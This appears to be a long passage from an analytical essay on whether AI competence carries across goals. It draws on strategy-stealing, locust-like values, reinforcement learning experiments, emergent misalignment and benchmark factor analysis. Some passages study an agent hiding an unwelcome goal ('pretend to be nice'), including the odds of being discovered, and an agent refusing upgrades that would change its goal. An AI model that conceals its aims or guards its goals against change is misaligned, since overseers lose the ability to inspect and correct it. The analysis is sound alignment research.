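Astra came first because it spent the least. Fable 5.2 took in $698, mostly from funeral programs and energy reports for builders, but spent more than that on advertising and other expenses. About 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. The losses don't include the cost of running the models.

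Many businesses that people start would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the result is weak evidence of what these agents could earn in a year. The contrast with Vending-Bench is still informative because the agent there starts with a machine, a location and a supply of passing customers. In the real experiment, it had to think of something people wanted and then find those people, and the models were much weaker at this.

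Poor earning ability doesn't by itself count against the shared-competence claim, because an agent that can't make a profit has less money for any goal, whether that is making paperclips or curing diseases. If better models learn to run businesses well, that skill will help with all these goals and belong in M.

### Ends that each means serves badly

Money is little help in getting things that nobody sells or that payment would spoil. It is also unreliable when an agent must outrank rivals who can raise their own spending. Compute does little for goals whose success nobody can recognize, such as arranging a garden the way its late owner would have liked, or for goals that depend on slow events in the physical world. Influence works only on people and other agents, so it may get a bridge funded but can't make the bridge structurally sound. It is also a weak basis for projects that need people's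 support long after the conversation ends.

An agent with money, compute and influence can often use one where another falls short. For example, a drug developer could use money to pay for a trial, influence to recruit patients and compute to choose which molecules to test. But no combination of the three can replace a unique object, such as the last seed of a species.

Most manufacturing and construction goals have few of these problems, so it is reasonable to assume that agents pursuing them can use the same means. This assumption is least reasonable for goals that depend on unique objects, on rank or on what particular people freely choose.

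## Are some goals better than others at gaining power?

Agents that can use the same money, computing power and influence may have to compete for them. If some goals help an agent win that competition, two agents that start out equal could end up with very different amounts of these resources, even though they know the same things and want the same resources.

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) examines the opposite possibility. It considers a future in which some AI systems pursue what people want and others don't. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with other goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. If so, a group with half of the world's resources today could expect to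 control about half of the future. Christiano offers the assumption as a premise for other arguments rather than an established fact, and lists 11 ways it could fail.

### Copying in games

The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe. Suppose the player who moves second had a strategy that always won. The first player could mark any square, ignore that mark, and then follow the same strategy as if moving second. If the strategy called for the square already marked, the first player would mark any other square instead. An extra mark never hurts in tic-tac-toe, so both players would win. That is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof fails in chess, where a player must sometimes make a move that is worse than passing.

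Christiano's version involves many players acting at once and builds on a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares of a prize add up to 1. Taylor's games are also symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everybody does, not on who the player is.

Suppose 25 of 100 players form an alliance, and the other 75 know its strategy. The 75 can divide into three groups of 25 that each use the strategy independently. By symmetry, each of the four groups can expect a quarter of the prize, so the 75 can expect three-quarters. The guarantee is weaker when the numbers don't divide evenly. Against an alliance of 40, the other 60 can form only one group of 40, which guarantees them an expected share of at least half.

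Minorities have no such guarantee. In one of Taylor's games, only the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. A majority that secretly picks one of a million actions at random will take almost everything.

The theorem applies only if nobody can destroy part of the prize and both sides have the same options. The majority must also know what its opponents are doing and be able to imitate it. Taylor points out that imitation is harder outside a game, because a good plan depends on facts such as an agent's location. For example, a company whose factory stands on a plain can't copy its rival's plan to mine the hill behind the rival's factory.

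### Scruples, fragile bodies and other handicaps

Some of Christiano's exceptions concern people rather than goals. It may be harder to build AI systems that reliably do what people want than systems that pursue something simpler. People may bicker while a rival acts as a single agent. A pandemic that killed people would not harm machines. Christiano also worries that people will give their resources to an AI whose goals they have misjudged.

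In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai objects that people may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replies that people can leave the strategy to a capable AI and tell it to make money and keep them in control of the company and its profits.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar distinction in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* Parents who hire a security guard to protect their children supply the values, and the guard supplies the labor. Human values could therefore remain competitive even if humans became uncompetitive at almost every job. But Carlsmith argues that some values may be at a disadvantage even when equally skilled agents serve them:

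- An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies to choose from.
- An agent that cares about something fragile, such as human bodies, has to protect it.
- An agent that wants its successors to share its goal has to spend effort on making sure they do.
- An agent that stops to consider whether a strategy is acceptable may act later than one that doesn't.

None of these handicaps comes from having a petty or bizarre goal. An agent that wants people to live well may have to act with scruples and protect fragile human bodies, while a paperclip maximizer needs to do neither. If an agent's goal does affect how much power it can gain, agents with familiar human goals could be among those that gain less.

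### Paying once or paying every time

How much a handicap matters depends on whether it affects the agent once or repeatedly. Suppose two agents each start with 100 units of resources. The first agent's resources grow by 10 percent per period. The second's would grow equally fast, but its values impose one of three handicaps.

| Cost to the second agent | Its share of the total after 100 periods | After 1,000 periods |
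|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of its resources, once, at the start | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 1 unit at the end of every period | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Growth of 9 percent instead of 10 | 28.6% | 0.01% |

When the second agent grows more slowly, it falls a little further behind each period. After 100 periods, the first agent has about 2.5 times as much as the second, or 71 percent of the total. A one-time loss of 1 percent leaves the shares almost unchanged, however long the competition lasts.

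The middle row shows that a recurring loss need not be ruinous. Losing 1 unit per period soon becomes trivial to an agent that keeps growing, and over the whole competition it does the same damage as losing 10 units at the start. A recurring loss is decisive only if it grows along with the agent, and even then it may take a long time. If the second agent lost a millionth of its resources each period, the first would need about 700,000 periods to have twice the second's resources.

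According to Christiano, AI systems that care more than people do about the distant future gain a one-time advantage from this difference. Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could cause the loss of much of the future's potential value.

### Taking happiness to other galaxies

In 2012, the researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to two civilizations that begin colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed first and start creating happy lives once they had reached the most distant galaxies available.

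Until then, the Eudaimonians would only need to carry instructions for creating happy lives later. A probe that can cross space and copy itself already needs a vast store of technical and astronomical information. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might add a billionth to that store and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. These figures are illustrative, but they could be wrong by a factor of a million without changing the conclusion much.

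The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach, which limits how long probes can compete for new territory. Without that limit, even a tiny difference in speed would eventually be decisive, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones. The probes' goal is also unlikely to change on the way, because computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors far more reliably than living things can.

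The argument depends on a goal that can be postponed. The Eudaimonians may have to wait billions of years for most of the happiness they want. An agent that wants to help people alive today has to spend resources on them now, and if it spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every period, it is in the bottom row of the table. An agent's power here depends more on its patience than on what it wants. A patient agent that wants paperclips and a patient one that wants happy lives can follow the same policy until the race is over.

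### A rival with nothing to save for

Carlsmith considers locust-like values the hardest case for strategy-stealing. Paperclip makers want resources to make something, so they don't want to waste them, but a locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

For example, suppose two agents each own 45 stars and compete for another 80 by burning stars for fuel. As in the earlier contest between companies, each agent's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If both want stars to build things, each does best to burn 20, and each ends up with 65. If they had agreed to split the prize instead, each would have had 85.

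A locust burns all 45 of its stars. Its rival's best response is to burn 15 and keep 30. The rival then wins 20 of the 80 stars in the prize, for a total of 50, and the locust wins the other 60. If the rival also burned all its stars, it would win half the prize but end up with only 40. An agreement to burn fewer won't help, because the locust likes burning stars and has no reason to agree.

If more races follow, copying the locust may be worthwhile after all, since the stars won now will help win others later. Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources this way early on, when doing so increased the amount they could eventually use. They would stop as the universe filled up, because there would be little left to win.

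How much burning fuel would help is also uncertain. Once a probe is traveling close to the speed of light, extra energy saves very little time. Sending more probes might help more. If defending a galaxy is much easier than attacking one, an agent that arrives first can keep it with few resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defense has the advantage at about 80 percent, and estimates that unrestrained locusts would destroy about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is much less sure about how wars in space would go. If territory needs constant defense, agents must keep using resources to hold it, which is a greater burden for those that would rather use them for something else.

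### Would competition eliminate narrow goals?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* applies this reasoning about stars to minds. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but doubts that one would survive training, repeated self-improvement and competition. Unlike rivals that value capability for its own sake, such an agent has to keep translating its goal into new terms as its understanding grows. It also has to keep wanting paperclips after learning that it acquired the goal by accident.

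Yudkowsky's reply about doing science "for now" also applies to growth. An agent that wants paperclips can grow as fast as possible for now if that will lead to more paperclips later. Competition can't favor one of two agents that behave identically, even if they plan to do different things at the end.

The essay answers that the usefulness of science to a paperclip maximizer doesn't settle which agents selection will favor. This is partly right, because Yudkowsky's reply is about success at the agent's own goal, while selection depends on how much the agent survives and grows. A fully competent agent can achieve its goal without gaining any power. For example, an agent that wants one statue repaired may repair it perfectly and then stop, leaving the rest of the world to others because its goal gives it no reason to compete.

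A patient agent that always wants more paperclips would grow almost as fast as an agent that values only growth. Any remaining gap comes from the paperclip maximizer protecting its goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders that would follow. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse an upgrade that made it grow faster but stop wanting paperclips. An agent that valued only growth would accept the upgrade and grow faster as a result.

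The selection argument therefore depends on how often an upgrade requires an agent to give up its goal. If nearly every improvement in planning or engineering can leave the goal unchanged, as better brakes don't change a driver's destination, the maximizer loses very little. If major improvements regularly require an agent to give up what it wants, the maximizer is at a repeated disadvantage, which could be decisive. But the work of translating the goal may not grow with the agent, because a maximizer that has worked out what counts as a paperclip under a new theory of physics can copy the answer to a million factories.

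The rivals may also have handicaps. An agent that values intelligence for its own sake would keep building better minds even after they stopped helping it grow. Competition favors whatever survives and spreads, which need not be intelligent. One reader of the essay suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few very clever ones, as ants thrive without large brains. The author replies that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

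Selection also takes time, and the essay acknowledges that an agent with a narrow goal, such as making paperclips, might win early and eliminate its rivals. It argues that this agent would still need intelligence to repair itself, supervise its descendants and watch for new threats. That is a good reason to expect the winner to remain capable, but not to expect it to stop wanting paperclips.

### Help, resistance and concealment

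So far the competitors have reacted only to each other's moves, but people and other agents also react to goals. An agent that wants to cure diseases may find volunteers, donors and staff who accept lower pay because they want the cures too, while one that wants to turn the world into paperclips will find people trying to stop it. If both start with the same resources, and help raises the first agent's growth from 10 to 11 percent per period while resistance lowers the second's to 9 percent, the first will have about six times as much as the second after 100 periods.

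An agent with an unpopular goal can try to hide it. Yudkowsky includes "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies that a paperclip maximizer would adopt if doing so served its goal. Pretending may take little effort, since an agent that runs an honest steel company for decades has little to hide except its reasons. The risk of discovery is a bigger problem. If others have a 1 percent chance per period of finding out, and would then take everything, the agent has only a 37 percent chance of lasting 100 periods. On average, this risk reduces its resources about as much as growing at 9 percent per period instead of 10. The risk rises if others can inspect the agent's plans or internal workings.

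Popularity can also slow an agent's growth, because people who give money for cures usually want them soon and may object if the agent invests the money for a century. If their help adds a percentage point to the agent's growth rate and early spending subtracts one, it grows no faster than an agent with neither the help nor the pressure to spend early.

Resistance could matter most against locusts, because they have no interest in compromise and everyone else therefore has a reason to stop them before they become strong. Carlsmith discusses bans on creating agents with such values and enforced limits on reproduction, military power and the colonization of space. These measures might remove the locusts' advantage, but Carlsmith warns that the control they require could become tyrannical or halt progress.

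In the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g), the extra effort of gaining means for an unwelcome goal belongs in s(g), even if the agent buys the same steel and computers as everyone else. This effort depends on who else is present. On an empty planet, the agent that wants cures would have no donors and the paperclip maximizer would have no enemies. Among people who understood both goals, the paperclip maximizer could need much more effort to gain the same means.

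## Do pretrained models carry their ability over to new objectives?

AI developers adapt one model to many objectives. This is similar to comparing a paperclip maximizer with an agent that wants to cure diseases, which nobody can do yet. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of general data, which produces a pretrained model (also called a base model or foundation model), and then train it further for particular uses. If most competence is shared across objectives, the pretrained model should already have most of the ability that each objective requires, and the later training should add little ability.

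### The two stages

In the general stage, a language model learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Zhu points out that this can teach a model about the world, because text describes events, actions and their consequences. Depending on where a passage breaks off, the model is trained to predict what someone will do, what will result, or what action led to a change.

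The later stage usually combines fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of the output its developers want, with reinforcement learning, which makes attempts that earned a reward more likely. The reinforcement learning tasks are often mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check.

In the sum C(g) = K + M + s(g), the general stage counts mostly toward K, the shared knowledge, and training toward one objective counts toward s(g). This division is imperfect because later training also teaches widely useful skills, such as following instructions. The amount of computation used in each stage is a poor measure of what the model learned there. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words and receive only a signal that its final answer was wrong, so a second stage can be long because learning was slow, not because there was much to learn.

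### From internet video to a robot arm

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. The model learned to predict an abstract summary of hidden parts of each video. Because the model didn't have to predict every pixel, it could ignore unpredictable details such as the position of each blade of grass.

The researchers then froze this model and trained a smaller network to predict how a robot arm's movements would change what a camera saw. They used less than 62 hours of robot recordings, or about one hour for every 16,000 hours of general video. The recordings didn't include rewards or say what the operator was trying to do.

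A person gives the arm a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible movements, makes the movement whose predicted outcome looks closest to the photograph, and then plans again. Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded behavior. Octo's training data included the collection from which the 62 hours came and more than a million robot recordings from other sources.

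| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that knowledge gained without any robot can make a robot more competent. But a large amount of general video isn't enough. Assran and colleagues also adapted Cosmos, a model trained on 20 million hours of video, to the same robot data. In one of the laboratories, the robot using Cosmos reached the intended position in 80 percent of attempts but never picked up an object and put it elsewhere. Because Cosmos generates video, planning each movement took four minutes, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, which evaluated ten times as many options.

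The researchers also did some of the goal-specific work. They tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, so the system did not have to work out those steps.

The same frozen video model was useful for very different objectives. With a small added network, it predicted what a person in a kitchen would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five guesses 39.7 percent of the time, averaged across types of action. The best earlier system, which was built for this task and had about eight times as many parameters, scored 27.6 percent.

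### What a base model can do in 256 tries

A higher score after reinforcement learning could mean that a model has gained a new ability or that it uses an old one more reliably. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k tries is correct.

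Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of its tries and problem B in 2 percent, and reinforcement learning changes these figures to 90 percent and 0 percent. The average success rate on a single try rises from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 tries at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. The trained models did better on one try, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did. In another experiment, training raised success on a single try from 26.1 to 42.5 percent but lowered the share of problems the model could solve in 256 tries.

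Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one test, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programs are also very hard to get right by guessing, because they must pass many tests. And the base models gave a high probability to the solutions the trained models wrote, which suggests the base models could have produced them too.

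These results suggest that the models learned most of their reasoning ability before anyone chose an objective for them, as expected under the shared-competence claim. But an ability that appears once in 256 tries is of little use unless something can recognize the correct answer. Making it reliable is a large practical improvement, and the work of doing so can count toward s(g). Because of the narrowing, a model that has become better at one set of problems may also have lost rare solutions that another objective needed.

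*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found the same limit in physics problems where a change in physical conditions can make a familiar formula wrong. Training on 190 problems improved a small model's results on other sets of problems too, but it rarely helped with physical mechanisms that the base model had failed to handle in 64 tries. Base models from two developers had trouble with many of the same mechanisms, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The order of difficulty was also similar for two models from the same family, one three times the size of the other. Many models therefore seem to share some gaps in general knowledge, and a different objective or a moderately larger model won't necessarily fill them.

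### Learning from random rewards

If a model already has an ability, even a very poor training signal might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with whether its answers were correct. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 percent of a set of 500 math problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain, in percentage points |
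|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Part of the explanation is that the model already tended to reason by writing computer code, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65 percent of its answers, and those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. After training with the unhelpful rewards, it used code in more than 90 percent of its answers. If each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, going from 65 to 90 percent would have raised the score by about 8 points, so the increased use of code explains a substantial part of the gain from random rewards but not all of it. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that the training method itself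 favors whatever a model already tends to do, because it limits the size of each change.

The effect largely disappeared in other model families. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. On a 2025 competition whose problems were written after the Qwen model's training data was collected, even that model gained at most 4.5 points from the imperfect rewards. This fits the hypothesis of *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) that random rewards lead Qwen models to recall memorized answers. Recalling answers would be much weaker evidence of shared competence than being able to reason.

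Memorization can't be the full explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to test versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its general training. After 34 billion tokens of general training, 500 steps of reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised the model's accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points. After 3,896 billion tokens, the same reinforcement learning raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5 percent. The longer general training had evidently prepared the model to do arithmetic, even though this barely showed in its accuracy before reinforcement learning.

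OLMo 2 then entered a stage of training on more carefully chosen data. After 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1 percent of what it had already seen, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of that improvement. In later versions, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Whether random rewards improve accuracy therefore depends on a model's stage of training as well as its family.

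Mao and colleagues also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without that instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. Apparently, telling the model what kind of task to attempt was enough to bring out useful behavior in some runs, and chance determined which ones. A developer would still need correct answers to tell which run had gone well.

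### Problems that the base model never solves

Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble adding new abilities because it learns from the model's own successes. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and training uses eight tries at a time. In 99.2 percent of these groups, all eight tries fail and get the same reward, so the rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case, significantly improving on a base model with rewards for final answers alone can require an exponential number of tries.

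In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular movie quote. When only the complete quote earned a reward, a model that already produced it about 3.5 percent of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5 percent never learned. But a reward that rises as the output gets closer to the target can teach a model something it would almost never have produced by itself. Such a reward is easy to write for a quote but much harder to write for an unsolved scientific problem, because nobody knows which steps lead to the solution.

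Another approach is to show the model a few solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave each model 256 tries at every problem to find the limit of its ability. A stronger model then wrote worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit. The researchers trained the model on these solutions and then with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process twice. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 points on average, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

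Much of the new ability must have come from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can discover such solutions unaided. But the models must have been missing little, because a few dozen worked examples would not teach mathematics to a model that knew none. Similarly, *Where RL Breaks* (2026) found that for nearly half of the questions a model failed on one attempt, another of its attempts succeeded.

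Longer training can also help. According to *Where RL Breaks*, prolonged reinforcement learning, as in the 2025 method ProRL, goes further than the usual short runs, but even then a model builds new strategies only from skills it already has. This limit is looser than it sounds, because combining old skills can produce something new. For example, long division consists of multiplication and subtraction, but a child who can do both still has to learn it.

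Most of these experiments used short training runs on open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Shao and colleagues limit their conclusion to training on the scale of open research projects, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base model's abilities. The results are therefore weak evidence about what the largest companies' training runs add.

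### Does a change of aims leave ability intact?

The later training described so far mostly aimed at correct answers. A harder test of the shared-competence claim is to change a model's apparent goals and see whether it remains as capable. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the original 2025 finding, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power and society.

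Later work produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The change to the model can be very small. One version used a rank-1 adapter, which alters a table of parameters using one number per row and one per column. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means learning 10,000 numbers instead of changing all 25 million separately.

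Such a small adjustment could hardly teach a model medicine, finance and politics, so the model must be using knowledge it already had. Its new aims may also come largely from its earlier training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment varies from question to question, and that they could partly predict how badly a model would answer a question from its internal activity before the narrow training.

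Pretrained models may not stay equally capable when they are trained on a new objective. To find out, researchers have to compare scores on the same skills before and after that training, using carefully chosen tests. A model trained to write insecure code will do worse on a test of secure programming even if it has forgotten nothing. Asking it to find the flaws in somebody else's code would be a fairer test of what it still knows.

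Other kinds of later training can damage ability. The language model that researchers trained to predict protein shapes, for example, became worse at general knowledge and reasoning. Clay and colleagues report that random rewards make a model worse when the training covers a wide range of prompts, because the rewards reinforce arbitrary behavior of every kind. These losses seem to come from the training process rather than from a conflict between the new objective and the old knowledge. If so, mixing in general data or changing the model less should reduce them. A loss that remained after these precautions would be much better evidence that the objective itself limits competence.

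### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can be excellent at its original task and still be of little use for a new one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting a sun in 10 million solar systems. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. For solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

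The researchers then gave the model a closely related task, predicting the force of gravity on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. They fine-tuned the model on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best described the model's answers. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

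The comparison is somewhat unfair because the transformer had to infer the masses from the planets' movements. A planet's own mass barely affects its path when its sun is far heavier, so that mass may have been almost impossible to recover. This could explain part of the failure in the larger test, but it is less convincing for the test on our solar system, where the model had seen some of the true forces.

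A more general explanation is that predicting orbits doesn't require the concept of force. Johannes Kepler predicted them accurately from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them. A model trained only to predict positions may keep only what that objective requires, as MuZero does when trained to predict rewards.

Vafa and colleagues found direct evidence of this in the board game Othello. Models trained on the moves of many games nearly always predicted legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one of them to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on the reconstructed board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had kept enough information to choose a legal move, but not enough to reconstruct the board accurately. Models that represented the true board better also did better on new tasks, such as identifying which player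 had more pieces.

Training that seems general can therefore produce only narrow knowledge. A model can predict orbits without learning a law of gravity, but a model that also had to predict tides, falling stones and the paths of rockets would benefit from one law that covers them all. This difference in variety would explain why a model trained on a million hours of varied video was useful for controlling a robot, while a model trained on millions of solar systems couldn't calculate a force. But nobody has shown that variety is the decisive difference, since the models also differ in size, design and the tasks they were tested on.

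Designers can instead build some of the structure into a model. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a network designed around Newton's laws of motion recovered the law of gravity from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates which built-in assumptions would lead an ordinary transformer to the same result. This approach works well when designers already know what structure to build in, but they seldom know that for an unsolved problem.

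### Are some goals too strange for a pretrained model?

One suggestion in the discussion of Millidge's essay *Orthogonality is expensive* was that pretrained models have a limited kind of orthogonality. They can pursue any goal plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a person might have. A model that has read millions of texts by people trying to cure diseases, win elections or sell shoes would pursue those goals well, but it might do much worse with a goal nobody has ever had.

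This is a reasonable guess, and some of the evidence above supports it. Clay and colleagues used fine-tuning to make the movie quote more or less likely before reinforcement learning began. Models that already tended to produce the quote learned quickly, while those made less likely to produce it failed when only the complete quote earned a reward. But a quote is a single behavior, whereas an agent with an unfamiliar goal may be able to reach it through familiar steps, as a paperclip maximizer might by running an ordinary steel company.

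Mao and colleagues' experiments suggest that the type of step a task requires matters more than its subject. They asked OLMo 2 to look up facts they had invented, sometimes combining two of them. After 462 billion tokens of general training, reinforcement learning with correct rewards brought the model to 97.5 percent on this task but only 8.5 percent on arithmetic. Yet the invented facts were new to the model, while arithmetic problems are common in ordinary text.

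A better test would compare a familiar goal with a strange one in the same simulated world. In a warehouse, for example, the familiar goal could be to ship every order on time, and the strange one to make the total weight on each shelf a prime number of kilograms. Researchers would adjust the two goals until a network without pretraining needed the same number of attempts to learn each. They would then give both goals to a pretrained model, with equally clear instructions.

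Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn either goal without pretraining, and a pretrained model needs 100 for the familiar goal and 1,000 for the strange one. Pretraining would save 99 percent of the attempts on the familiar goal and 90 percent on the strange one, so most of the ability would carry over to both, though the strange goal would still require ten times as much goal-specific learning. If the strange goal took the pretrained model 9,000 attempts, pretraining would save only 10 percent, and a strong form of the suggestion that competence depends on the goal would be correct.

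Strange goals may also differ from familiar ones in ways unrelated to the training data. To rule this out, researchers could take an ordinary goal, such as winning auctions, and pretrain two models that differ only in whether their data contains descriptions of people pursuing it. If the model without those descriptions learned almost as quickly, general knowledge would account for most of its ability to learn the goal. If it learned slowly, researchers could test whether partial credit or a few worked examples helped it catch up, as they did for other tasks that base models could not learn from final results alone.

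## Are systems that do well at one kind of task good at the rest?

If a pretrained model supplies most of the ability that many objectives require, a model that beats its rivals at one kind of task should usually beat them at others too. Researchers can check this using published results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.

### One number for many scores

Suppose four models take three tests and get these scores:

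| Model | Writing | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 60 |

The correlation is 0.8 between writing and math, and 0.9 between coding and each of the others. One weighted average can therefore replace the three columns. The average that captures as much of the variation between models as possible is called the first principal component, and here it captures 91 percent. Most of the rest comes from B and D being better at writing than at math, while A and C are better at math.

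A related method, factor analysis, estimates hidden quantities that would explain why the scores rise and fall together. If one quantity explains most of the shared variation, researchers call it a general factor. A general factor is a pattern in the scores and may not correspond to a single mechanism inside the models.

The share of the variation that the first component explains depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of p tests has the same correlation r, that share is (1 + (p − 1)r)/p. When r = 0.79, the share is 81 percent for 12 tests and 83 percent for five. When r = 0, it is 8 percent for 12 tests and 20 percent for five.

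A general factor would fit the idea that many skills draw on the same knowledge. It would not be direct evidence about final goals, because a tester chose the tasks in the columns. The table would look the same whether the four models had the same final goal or four different ones.

### What the analyses found

Burnell and colleagues analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks in an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors rather than one dominant factor, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning.

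Most later analyses found one large factor. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) studied 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used fewer models but also found one. The newest data is in Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which analyzed a leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026.

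| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal component analysis treats all variation as shared, even measurement error, while factor analysis allows for errors specific to each test. The choice of tests also affects the results. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a coding test and a difficult knowledge test outside the five-test set had a correlation of only 0.04, although that figure could be based on as few as five models.

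The pattern also appears before developers adapt models to particular uses. Ruan and colleagues, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), found that a few components could summarize the scores of 77 pretrained base models.

Zhu also asked whether tests of paid professional work measure something distinct. The four benchmarks of this kind, out of 12, did not form a separate factor. However, three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did. The improvement on the four work benchmarks was about 4 percent of the variation in scores, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. One number therefore summarizes these models well, but it probably leaves something out.

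### Models that get better at everything at once

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Among children of exactly the same age, the correlation would nearly vanish. Scores on different tasks can correlate across AI models for a similar reason, since newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything.

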